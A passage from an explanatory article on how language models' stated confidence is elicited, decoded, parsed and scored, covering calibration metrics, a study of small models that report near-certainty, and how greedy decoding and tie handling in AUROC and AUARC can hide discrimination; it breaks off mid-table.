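# Elicitation effort and measured capability: how decoding, prompts and parsing can hide a language model's ability to express confidence

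## How a language model's confidence is obtained and scored

A language model is a program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to follow instructions, and they tend to answer in the same fluent tone whether the answer is right or wrong. People therefore also want an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. A reader can use this estimate to decide how far to trust the answer, and an automated system can use it to decide when to abstain or send the question to a person or a stronger model.

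Researchers disagree about whether models can supply such an estimate. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) review studies on both sides and attribute part of the conflict to the great variety of methods for measuring confidence. Any such test measures the model together with a protocol: the wording of the prompt, the confidence scale, the decoding method, the program that parses the reply, the rule for marking answers right or wrong, and the formula for computing the score.

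### Tokens, probabilities and decoding

A language model reads and writes tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, or one or more digits, so the number 95 is one token for some models and two for others. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) puts the typical size at tens or hundreds of thousands.

Given some text, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

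$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, set to 1 for now. The result is the next-token distribution. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a four-word vocabulary. In their example, "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

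The model's own computation ends with these probabilities. A separate procedure, decoding, picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model then runs again on the longer text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "all", so it gives the same output every time as long as the probabilities don't change. Hydari and Iqbal note that on commercial services they can change slightly between identical requests. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "the" about one time in three.

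Temperature reshapes the probability distribution before the decoder draws a token. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. At 10, the four words have probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27, so the distribution is nearly uniform. A temperature of exactly 0 would require dividing by zero, so most software uses greedy decoding instead. Every setting ranks the tokens in the same order of probability. In the words of *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026), temperature "does not change what the model knows"; it changes how widely the decoder explores a distribution the model has already produced.

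### Three ways to get a confidence value

The direct way to obtain a language model's confidence is to prompt the model for both an answer and a number, say from 0 to 100. The number is its stated confidence, which most papers call verbalized confidence. The tester needs only the text of the reply, and the request adds only a few tokens, however long the answer is. Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, favour the method for these reasons, since it works on any model and for any kind of question.

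The position of the confidence number in the reply matters because a model that answers first can base the number on both the question and its answer, but if the number comes first, the model has only the question. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore treats confidence before and after reasoning as estimates based on different information.

Token confidence skips the asking. The model has already assigned a probability to every token of the answer it wrote, and the tester reads those probabilities off. On a multiple-choice question the answer is one letter and its probability will do as it stands. For a longer answer $y$ of $n$ tokens to a question $x$, the probabilities multiply:

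$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Long answers then score low merely for being long, so many researchers take the $n$-th root, which gives an average probability per token. Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Its sequence probability is 0.36 and its length-normalized probability is 0.71. These are two quite different confidences for one answer from one model, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists both among the versions in use. There is a further difficulty, which Yang and colleagues raise: token probabilities partly reflect grammar and word choice. "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" compete for probability although they are the same answer.

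The remaining method is to sample several answers and count how many agree. The tester asks the same question ten times, and if seven replies name Canberra, the confidence in Canberra is 0.7. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes the intuition that a confident model should give consistent answers when asked again. Steyvers and Peters point to a similar theory of human confidence, in which certainty comes from the consistency of the candidate answers a person generates.

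Agreement among replies can measure confidence only if sampling can produce different replies. Under greedy decoding, all ten are identical, so every question gets a confidence of 1. Free-form replies must also be grouped by meaning before they are counted. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes one such method, semantic entropy, which groups two replies together when each implies the other and then measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups. A model that makes the same mistake in all ten replies still gets the highest agreement score.

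| Source of the value | Access the tester needs | Extra cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text of the reply | A few tokens |
| Token confidence | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | Almost nothing |
| Agreement among samples | Text, and sampling that varies | One more full answer per sample, plus the sorting |

A fourth procedure, P(True), could go in either of the first two rows. The model writes an answer, the tester asks in a second prompt whether that answer is true, and the confidence is the probability the model assigns to "true" versus "false". Steyvers and Peters classify P(True) as an implicit measure because it reads probabilities, but *Same Answer, Different Confidence* groups it with the stated measures because the model is rating a proposed answer.

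Only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, allow everything in the table without restriction. OpenAI's commercial API, for example, returns log probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, according to its reference page *Create chat completion*. On a scale from 0 to 100, a tester therefore can't see the probabilities of most of the 101 possible values. A tester can request up to 128 replies at once, and OpenAI bills for the tokens in all of them.

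Reasoning models, which generate a long stretch of working before they answer, often give outside testers less access. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes an error, returned by most of the GPT-5 series, that log probabilities are unavailable with reasoning models. The same developer did get some from GPT-5.1. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, a request to Claude Opus 5 returns an error if it sets the temperature to anything other than the default, and Anthropic tells users of the newer Claude Fable 5.2 to leave the setting out. Outside testers therefore cannot select greedy decoding on Opus 5.

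Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that these sources of confidence are not interchangeable, because a model can have good token confidence and poor stated confidence, or the reverse. They also count hedging and refusal as signals of confidence. Readers notice these signals, but they are harder to quantify.

### Calibration and discrimination

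Scoring uses two values for each answer, a confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1 and a label $y_i$ that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. For example, 70 percent of the answers a calibrated model gives at confidence 0.7 are right. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

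The usual summary of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in it. A score of zero is perfect. The score depends somewhat on the choice of bins. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width, and Yang and colleagues use twenty. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that papers rarely justify their choice.

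The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the true probability that its answer is right. If that probability is $q$ and the model reports $c$, the expected penalty is $q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2$. The derivative with respect to $c$ is $2(c-q)$, so the penalty is lowest at $c = q$ and rises as $c$ moves away from $q$ in either direction.

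For discrimination the standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a graph, but there is an easier reading, which Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, describe as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with a tie counting as half a win:

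$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

where $c^{+}$ is the confidence of the right answer and $c^{-}$ that of the wrong one. A value of 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is a perfect ranking. Some papers, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's among them, print the formula without the second term. For token probabilities, which almost never tie, the omission is harmless. Stated confidence ties all the time, because models reuse a few round numbers, and without the half-point a model that always writes the same number would score 0 instead of 0.5.

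Take ten answers, six of them right, and three models that report their confidence differently. With ten equal-width bins the scores are:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 for all ten answers | 0.35 | 0.3625 | 0.5 |
| 60 for all ten answers | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 99 for the six right answers, 95 for the four wrong | 0.374 | 0.361 | 1 |

In the top row, all the answers fall into one bin with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.6, a gap of 0.35. The six right and four wrong answers form 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and every pair is tied on confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5. The model that writes 60 every time has no gap, but its confidence still doesn't help anyone tell which four answers are wrong. Yang and colleagues also observe that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated and barely informative.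 Closing the gap lowers the Brier score by 0.1225, which is 0.35 squared, the amount that miscalibration had added.

The model in the bottom row has the worst ECE of the three, and its replies seem at a glance to be sure of everything, yet its confidence is 99 whenever it is right and 95 whenever it is wrong. Relabelling 99 as "right" and 95 as "wrong" would give a perfect error detector and leave AUROC unchanged, since AUROC depends only on order. Very little variation in confidence is needed to change AUROC. If the model that always writes 95 wrote 60 for just one of its wrong answers, it would win 6 of the 24 bets and tie the other 18, for an AUROC of 0.625.

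Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than ECE for deployment, because it ignores whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. That seems right for a user who reads "95 percent" and acts on it. AUROC is more useful for finding out whether a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because a model can reach an ECE of zero without telling them apart.

### From internal state to published score

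A published figure such as "AUROC 0.5" is the result of several steps. As the model processes the question and its own answer, numbers pass through its layers. From this internal activity, the model computes a next-token distribution at the place where the confidence number belongs. Decoding picks a token, and the chosen tokens form a text. A parser searches that text for a number. A metric then combines the parsed numbers with labels that mark each answer as right or wrong.

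Information can be lost at every step. The model's internal activity may differ between right and wrong answers without affecting the confidence number. Researchers look for such differences with probes, which are small classifiers applied directly to the activity. The probability distribution over confidence numbers may also differ, but if 95 is the most probable number in both cases, greedy decoding writes 95 for both. Expected-value decoding, which averages the possible numbers weighted by their probabilities, would keep some of the difference. The reply may also contain a sensible "about seventy percent" that is missed by a parser that handles only digits.

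A parser can also fail by reading the wrong part of a reply. According to Anthropic's guide, replies from Claude Opus 5 can begin with a block of reasoning, and code that takes the first block as the answer will fail. The evaluator must also decide how to handle replies that yield no number. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* computes accuracy over all replies and the confidence metrics only over those with a valid number. This is reasonable, but the two figures can then describe different sets of answers. The labels can be wrong as well. In an example from Sarfati and colleagues, the answer key lists "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and the model writes "the FBI". A strict string comparison marks the answer wrong, so high confidence in it counts as overconfidence.

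Later steps cannot recover information that earlier steps lost. If the distribution over confidence numbers is identical after right and wrong answers, no decoder, parser or metric can use those numbers to separate the two. But the distribution depends on the prompt as well as the model, so the same model may produce a more informative one if the tester rewords the request or lets it reason first.

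This is why capacity and performance need separate names. Performance is what a model did under one protocol, while capacity is what it can do under some feasible protocol. Barring luck and scoring errors, one successful protocol establishes a capacity, but a null result, meaning no sign of the ability, applies only to the protocol that produced it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense draw a similar distinction for stated confidence, where a single score mixes whether the model internally registers its uncertainty with whether it puts that uncertainty accurately into words. What counts as feasible varies, since a developer with the model's parameters can run protocols that a customer with a text interface cannot.

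The model that wrote 95 ten times and scored 0.5 may have had no information about which four answers were wrong. It may have had that information internally, but without any effect on the number. Or the probabilities of the other numbers may have risen after every mistake while the decoder kept writing 95. The score is the same in each case, so to find which link failed, the evaluator has to change one link, hold the others fixed, and see whether the score changes.

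## A null result: seven small models that almost always report near-certainty

In April 2026 Jon-Paul Cacioli, an independent researcher, tested stated confidence in seven small language models. Cacioli preregistered the study, filing the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting the data. The models came from four open-weight families, had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and were tuned to follow instructions. Cacioli ran them on consumer hardware, compressed to about five bits per parameter.

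The test used 524 questions from TriviaQA, a public collection of trivia questions with short answers. Each model received every question twice, once with a minimal request for a confidence from 0 to 100 and once with a prompt that listed ten verbal categories. An eighth model, trained on written reasoning from a stronger one, took the same test, for a total of 8,384 replies (8 × 524 × 2). All replies used greedy decoding.

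On the numeric prompt, an average of 91.7 percent of the parsed numbers were 95 or higher. Cacioli then screened each model with a procedure whose worst grade is Invalid. Cacioli had preregistered the prediction that at least four of the seven would get that grade, and all seven did. Their AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683.

This bunching at the top of the scale, whether the answer is right or wrong, is usually called saturation. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) used the term before Cacioli's study did, for Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size, also on TriviaQA. The confidence there is P(True), a probability read directly from the model without a decoder picking a number, so greedy decoding can't have caused the bunching, though it might have contributed in Cacioli's study.

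### How the screen reaches its verdict

The screen comes from personality testing. Clinical questionnaires such as the MMPI-3 include validity scales, which detect people who answer by a fixed habit or to make an impression, such as by denying every ordinary fault. When scores on these scales are too high, the clinician doesn't interpret the rest of the profile. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) applies the method to language models without claiming that they have personalities. A random number generator that endorsed 95 percent of its answers would also fail the screen, because its replies would contain no information about individual questions.

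For confidence on a 0–100 scale, the screen starts by reducing every number to one of two values. In the saturation study the cut is at 0.50 on a 0–1 scale, so 50 and above counts as high confidence and anything less as low. Next comes a degeneracy check: if the replies all fall on one side of the cut, there are no high and low groups to compare, and the signal fails. The screen then looks at the wrong answers alone and computes the share that carry high confidence. Cacioli calls this share $L$, after a scale on the MMPI-3, and a value of 0.95 or more earns the grade Invalid. The full screen has two further indices:

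$$L = P(\text{high} \mid \text{wrong}), \qquad F_p = P(\text{low} \mid \text{right}), \qquad \mathrm{RBS} = F_p - (1 - L)$$

$F_p$ detects when a model reports low confidence on most of its right answers. RBS is the rate of low confidence on right answers minus the rate on wrong answers, so it is negative when low confidence is more common on wrong answers, as it should be, and positive when the pattern is reversed.

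Cacioli calls saturation a failure of validity, not miscalibration, and the distinction is sound for a constant signal. If the answers a model gives with a reported confidence of 90 are right 70 percent of the time, the tester can relabel 90 as 70, correct the other values the same way, and get usable probabilities. If the model reports 95 every time, relabelling only produces another constant.

### A perfect signal that fails

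The trouble is that the screen can find a constant where the model didn't write one. Imagine a model that answers twenty questions, ten of them correctly, and writes 95 for each right answer and 60 for each wrong one. Its AUROC is 1. Every one of the twenty numbers is above 50, however, so the degeneracy check fails it, and $L$ is 1. Moving the cut changes everything:

| Lowest value that counts as high | $L$ | $F_p$ | RBS | AUROC after the cut |
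|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last two columns carry the same information. Once confidence has only two values, a right answer beats a wrong one with probability $(1-F_p)(1-L)$, and adding half the ties gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{after cut}} = \frac{1 - \mathrm{RBS}}{2}$$

RBS therefore measures discrimination using only which side of the cut each number fell on. With a cut at 50 and a model whose reported confidence rarely falls below 60, this discards nearly all the information in the numbers.

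Real models behave much like this one. In November 2026 Cacioli published a corrected version of *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026), the paper that specifies the screen, and reran the screen on the stated confidence of 33 models answering 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. The median model stated a confidence of 90 or more on 91 percent of the questions. The screen classified 24 of the 33 models as Invalid with a cut of 50, but 28 or 29 as Valid on the same replies with cuts between 90 and 95. The average AUROC on the raw confidence numbers was 0.697.

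The result for the seven small models therefore depends heavily on a threshold of 50, in a part of the scale they hardly used. A system that sends a question to a person whenever the model reports confidence below 50 would almost never send one, or would send some without catching the errors. But the result doesn't show that the numbers above 50 are unrelated to correctness.

The original screen could also be too lenient. In Cacioli's simulations, it passed as valid a response policy that gave high confidence on a random 80 percent of the questions, regardless of the answers. Under the corrected rules, a model is Valid only if the confidence interval of its RBS lies entirely below zero, which requires its confidence to measurably track correctness. A model can still pass with a raw AUROC close to chance, as Gemma 3 12B does at a cut of 95 with an AUROC of 0.505. Cacioli now recommends choosing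 one cut in advance, ideally the threshold at which someone will use the confidence, and reporting AUROC on the raw numbers separately.

The saturation study had also relied on evidence that the grades predict how useful a model's confidence will be. Cacioli's *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026), from the same month, provided that evidence by testing twenty large models that could keep or withdraw each answer and then bet on it or not. The fourteen Valid models had a mean AUROC of 0.624, and the three Invalid ones had a mean of 0.357. The seven small models don't fit this pattern well. Their AUROCs, which range from 0.527 to 0.683, are all well above the Invalid average, and the highest would have ranked third among the fourteen Valid models. That ranking is only a rough guide because the questions and the confidence format differ.

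One model, DeepSeek-R1, had pulled the Invalid average down with an AUROC of 0.031. Without it, the average was 0.520. In the November correction, Cacioli traced that score to 71 refusals by DeepSeek-R1 that the test software had recorded as confident errors. Cacioli also withdrew the claim that the screen predicts later performance, because the grades and the outcome had come from the same replies, which made the comparison nearly circular.

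### The distributions without the screen

The figures from the numeric prompt can be interpreted without a cut at 50. A model with the average ceiling rate gives 91.7 percent of its reports at 95 or higher, so its mean confidence is at least 0.917 × 0.95, or 0.87, even if all its other reports are zero. If it gets 60 percent of the questions right, its reports overstate its accuracy by at least 0.27 on average, and its ECE is at least that large.

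The evidence on discrimination is less uniform. With 262 right and 262 wrong answers, a model whose confidence was unrelated to correctness would have an AUROC within about 0.025 of 0.5 about two-thirds of the time, and ties make the spread narrower still. Chance does not plausibly explain an AUROC of 0.683, but 0.527 is so close to 0.5 that it hardly matters whether the difference is real.

There is a limit to how well a saturated model can rank its answers if all its top values count as ties. Suppose again that 8.3 percent of the reports fall below the ceiling and that half of the answers are wrong. In the best case every low report falls on an error. The low reports then cover 16.6 percent of the errors, and AUROC reaches 0.583:

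$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\max} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{0.083}{0.5} = 0.583$$

A model that scores 0.683 must be doing better than that in some way. It may be less saturated than average, it may make a smaller share of errors and so leave fewer for its low reports to cover, or its choice among 95, 98 and 100 may still partly track which answers are right. A ceiling rate can't detect the last possibility because it treats all reports of 95 or above as the same.

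Some saturated models' stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones only about as well as chance. In Cacioli's MMLU data, Gemma 3 1B wrote exactly 100 on 96 percent of the questions and had an AUROC of 0.498. In data from Yang and colleagues, Qwen1.5-7B-chat used at most six different values on each of ten benchmarks, and its AUROC never exceeded 0.508. Yet DeepSeek-R1, which had looked bad when asked to keep or withdraw its answers, reached 0.769 on MMLU when it stated a number. Saturation is compatible with all of these scores, so it is a reason to examine how well a model's confidence ranks its correct answers above its wrong ones.

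For the seven small models, the numeric condition gives a solid result on overconfidence but a mixed one on discrimination. The models differed more than "Invalid, seven out of seven" suggests.

### The ten-category prompt

The second prompt replaced the number with ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Cacioli found that this did not fix the problem in any of the seven models, even though words might be expected to spread the reports out, since a model can't fall back on a favourite round number. Cacioli also found that the format severely reduced accuracy on the questions themselves. The abstract puts six of the seven models below 5 percent accuracy, but the table of results shows only five below that level.

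Either count is surprising for models answering the same trivia questions as before, but the wording of the prompt may explain it. The prompt asks the model to classify its confidence in "the answer above", but there is no answer above and the prompt never asks for one. A model that follows the prompt literally returns only a category, and the grader marks the question wrong because it finds no answer. Only the raw replies could confirm that this happened in most cases, but it is a more likely cause than the ten phrases making a model lose its knowledge of trivia.

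Whatever the cause, we can't learn much about confidence from this condition. Five percent of 524 is 26, so each collapsed model had at most 26 right answers to compare with its wrong ones. If the explanation above is correct, many of the responses counted as wrong were not answers.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) ran a better-arranged version of the same test in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*. They used the same ten categories, but had the model answer first and then showed it the question together with its own answer. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct is in the size range of Cacioli's seven models. On TriviaQA, with greedy decoding and no room to reason, its ratings had an AUROC of 0.65 and an ECE of 0.06. It also used categories below the top of the scale. For a further experiment, the researchers took their high-confidence examples from "Likely", which stands for 0.6 to 0.7, and their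 low-confidence examples from "Unlikely". A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, favoured the high categories but used both ends of the scale, with an AUROC of 0.71.

The two studies differ in more than the prompt, including in their selection of questions, so the missing request for an answer may not fully explain why Cacioli's result differs from that of Kumaran and colleagues. Kumaran and colleagues' result does show that a 7-billion-parameter model can give graded reports in these ten categories under greedy decoding. Cacioli's categorical condition probably never tested whether categories help, so it is best not used as evidence on that question.

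### Did the models register difficulty?

Cacioli also checked whether the saturated numbers still contained some information. For each question, the confidence averaged across all the models tended to be higher when the question was easier for them as a group, with a correlation of 0.50. That seems high for reports that nearly all fall between 95 and 100.

Averaging, however, makes a weak signal look strong. Suppose each model's confidence has a correlation of only $\rho$ with difficulty, and that the rest of its variation is independent of the other models'. The average over $k$ models then has a correlation of

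$$r = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho^2 + (1-\rho^2)/k}}$$

With seven models, an $r$ of 0.50 requires a $\rho$ of only 0.21. So difficulty might account for less than 5 percent of the variation in any one model's reports and still produce the figure that Cacioli found.

Confidence can also track how hard a question is without tracking whether the model's own answer is right. For example, two models might both write 100 for questions about famous people and 95 for questions about obscure ones, and each get half of the obscure questions right, but not the same half. Each model's AUROC would be above 0.5 because its misses are concentrated among the obscure questions, where its confidence is lower. Within that group, neither model's confidence would separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A stricter test would compare models on the same question and check whether those that get it wrong report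 less confidence than those that get it right.

Early evidence from larger models points the same way. In *LLM Metacognition*, interim research from the company Pareto.ai, 19 frontier models predicted whether they could answer a question before attempting it. Their confidence followed a shared estimate of difficulty and was only weakly related to each model's own performance. Because the project is unfinished and concerns predictions made before answering, it supports little beyond the caution about the 0.50.

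Cacioli's study also found that token probabilities explained less than 1 percent of the variation in stated confidence. This could mean that stated confidence does not depend on whatever shapes the models' token probabilities, or it could reflect how little variation there was to explain, since more than nine in ten reports lay within five points of each other. The eighth model, which was trained on written reasoning, reported lower confidence when its reasoning on a question was longer, with a partial correlation of −0.36. At least one small model's stated confidence therefore varied systematically between questions under this protocol, though longer reasoning does not necessarily mean a wrong answer.

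### What Cacioli did not try

Cacioli says the study doesn't show an absence of internal uncertainty, and concludes that, in models of this size, a minimal request for a number fails to bring their internal signals into the reply. The first claim is well supported. The second assumes that each model had a signal about its own errors that didn't reach the reply, and a correlation with shared difficulty is weak evidence for that. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) went further by training one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to report more informative numbers.

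The restriction to small models may matter less than it seems for saturation itself, because many of the 33 models in the MMLU data also reported 90 or more almost all the time. Using only one set of questions and one pair of prompts matters more. Cacioli did not try a richer prompt, such as one that explains what the numbers mean, gives examples of low confidence or lets the model reason first. The 91.7 percent figure also excludes replies without a readable number, which could bias it in either direction.

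Nor did Cacioli try any temperature other than greedy decoding, so for each question the study recorded only the peak of the model's distribution.

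## Decoding: what is lost when only the most likely number is read

Suppose a model has answered two questions and is about to write its confidence in each answer. For question A it gives the number 95 a probability of 0.90 and the number 60 a probability of 0.10. For question B the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. Greedy decoding writes 95 both times. Expected-value decoding, which weights each number by its probability, gives

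$$E_A = 0.90 \times 95 + 0.10 \times 60 = 91.5, \qquad E_B = 0.55 \times 95 + 0.45 \times 60 = 79.25$$

The model's output distribution contains a gap of about 12 points that is absent from the printed replies. Cacioli's test of seven small models could not have detected such a gap.

A tester who can't see token probabilities can sample the number instead. A single draw is a noisy measurement because it is always either 95 or 60. Its standard deviation is $35\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability of 95. This is 10.5 points for A and 17.4 for B. Averaging ten draws divides these by $\sqrt{10}$, to 3.3 and 5.5.

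To see what this does to a score, imagine a test made up entirely of such pairs, in which the answer to A is always right and the answer to B always wrong:

| How the tester reads confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.5 |
| One sampled number | 0.675 |
| Mean of ten sampled numbers | 0.97 |
| Expected value | 1 |

These figures assume that the tester keeps the answer fixed and resamples only the number. If the model answers the question again each time, the ten numbers may refer to different answers, and their mean would then not be the model's confidence in any one of them.

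With the answer fixed, a single draw can't contain any information about correctness beyond what the distribution already has. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, state this formally: given the model's internal representation of the question, reasoning and answer, the sampled number is independent of whether the answer is right. It follows that the expected Brier score of a sampled number splits into three parts:

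$$\mathbb{E}\left[(C-Z)^2\right] = q(1-q) + (\mu - q)^2 + \sigma^2$$

Here $C$ is the sampled confidence on a 0–1 scale, $Z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $q$ is the probability that the answer is right, and $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of $C$. Expected-value decoding removes the last term, which is 0.011 for question A and 0.030 for B, so on average it never scores worse than a single draw. It can score worse than greedy decoding. If the answer to B is almost certainly right, the greedy 95 is a better report than the expected value of 79.

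The arithmetic also doesn't show that the 0.45 on question B reflects a possible mistake. A model might split its probability between 95 and 60 because it detects a possible mistake, or because both numbers often follow similar text. In the second case, expected values would still differ between questions, but the differences wouldn't help find errors.

### Expected values in GPT-3

This way of reading stated confidence goes back to *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022). The study used GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, and 21 arithmetic tasks. GPT-3 answered the questions, and the researchers scored only its confidence in those answers.

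In the main experiment, they fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3 on addition and subtraction questions. Each question's confidence label was GPT-3's own accuracy on that type of question. They then tested it on two other sets, one mostly of multiplication and division and the other of questions with several right answers, such as "Name a prime below 100."

A second experiment used no training. The prompt contained up to 50 examples, each with a question, GPT-3's answer and a suitable confidence. The researchers drew new examples for every question because, with a fixed set, GPT-3 tended to copy the last confidence in the prompt. To calculate GPT-3's confidence, they weighted each of the five most probable tokens by its probability. GPT-3 was visibly miscalibrated with few examples and began to improve at 25. At 50, it came close to the fine-tuned model, which had trained on more than 2,500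 examples.

Lin and colleagues describe expected values as "less in the spirit of verbalized probabilities" but useful for getting a sense of what the model can do. However, their 50-example results use expected values while their fine-tuned results use greedy decoding, so comparing the two mixes the effect of fine-tuning with the effect of decoding. The numbers GPT-3 would have printed after 50 examples might have been worse than the expected values.

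How much worse is hard to say. According to the paper, the two decoders differ more when the model has seen few examples, but its table comparing them covers only fine-tuned models:

| Confidence format and test set | Squared error, greedy → expected value | Calibration error, greedy → expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, several right answers | 22.0 → 21.5 | 16.4 → 14.6 |
| Numbers, multiplication and division | 15.5 → 15.0 | 19.0 → 18.9 |
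| Words, several right answers | 29.0 → 26.0 | 24.0 → 21.7 |
| Words, multiplication and division | 12.7 → 12.7 | 10.6 → 13.3 |

The squared error is the Brier score times 100, and the calibration error resembles ECE, with an equal number of answers in each bin. After fine-tuning, the choice of decoder hardly matters for numbers. Expected values improve on greedy decoding most for words, which makes sense because greedy decoding allows only five values (10, 30, 50, 70 and 90), while an even split of probability between "high" and "medium" gives an expected value of 60. But in one case expected values were clearly worse, with calibration error rising from 10.6 to 13.3.

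The table has no measure of discrimination, which is what matters for a model that always prints 95.

### Hundreds of values instead of eight

A more recent test does report discrimination. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to classify texts from four datasets and state a confidence from 0 to 100. Two datasets covered film-review sentiment, one covered question topics, and one covered how well products match a search query. On SST-2, the simpler of the sentiment sets, the model used only eight different values in 872 reviews, and more than half of its stated confidences were exactly 95. It used no more than twelve values on any dataset.

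The researchers then read the probabilities behind the digits. Qwen3-32B writes each digit as a separate token, so they averaged the tens digit and the units digit separately and added the results:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(x_1 = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(x_2 = d)$$

This gave at least 630 distinct values on every dataset and 2,227 on one of them, from a single reply per question.

The formula is an approximation, as Merdjanovska and colleagues acknowledge. It uses only the units-digit probabilities that follow the tens digit the model actually wrote. On question B from the opening example, the model writes a 9, after which the only possible units digit is 5. The formula gives 10 × (9 × 0.55 + 6 × 0.45) + 5 = 81.5, while the true expected value is 79.25. On question A it gives 92 instead of 91.5. The formula still ranks A above B, but it reduces the gap between them from 12.25 points to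 10.5.

A worse problem could arise with models that often write 100. The formula as printed covers only two digits, so it would count any probability on the first digit of 100 as probability of a number between 10 and 19. Anyone using the method with such a model would need to handle 100 separately.

Finer values improved the ranking of right and wrong answers only slightly, raising AUROC from 0.661 to 0.670 on average over the four datasets. ECE barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234. The paper's main result is a larger gain in AUARC, from 0.713 to 0.736, but the meaning of that gain depends on how AUARC treats ties.

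### How ties distort AUARC

AUARC is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. The curve plots the accuracy of the answers that remain after the least confident share is rejected, for every share from 0 to 1. The area is the average accuracy across all rejection rates. Unlike AUROC, it also goes up when the model answers more questions correctly.

When answers share the same reported confidence, a threshold keeps or rejects them all together, so most rejection rates can't be reached. For example, if a model is right 60 percent of the time and always writes 95, the evaluator can only reject nothing, for an accuracy of 0.6, or reject everything, for which the accuracy is 1 by convention. The area under a straight line between these two points is 0.8. Stepwise interpolation keeps the accuracy at 0.6 until the next reachable point, which gives an area of 0.6. A random ranking of the same answers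 would also score about 0.6, so the straight line adds about 0.2 to the model's score even though its constant report doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

This is enough to reverse a comparison of methods. On Qwen3-32B the results were:

| Source of confidence | AUARC, straight line (rank) | AUARC, stepwise (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four sampled answers | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) |
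| Stated confidence, greedy | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) |
| Stated confidence for the better of two guesses | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) |
| Mean of four sampled stated confidences | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) |
| Token confidence | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) |

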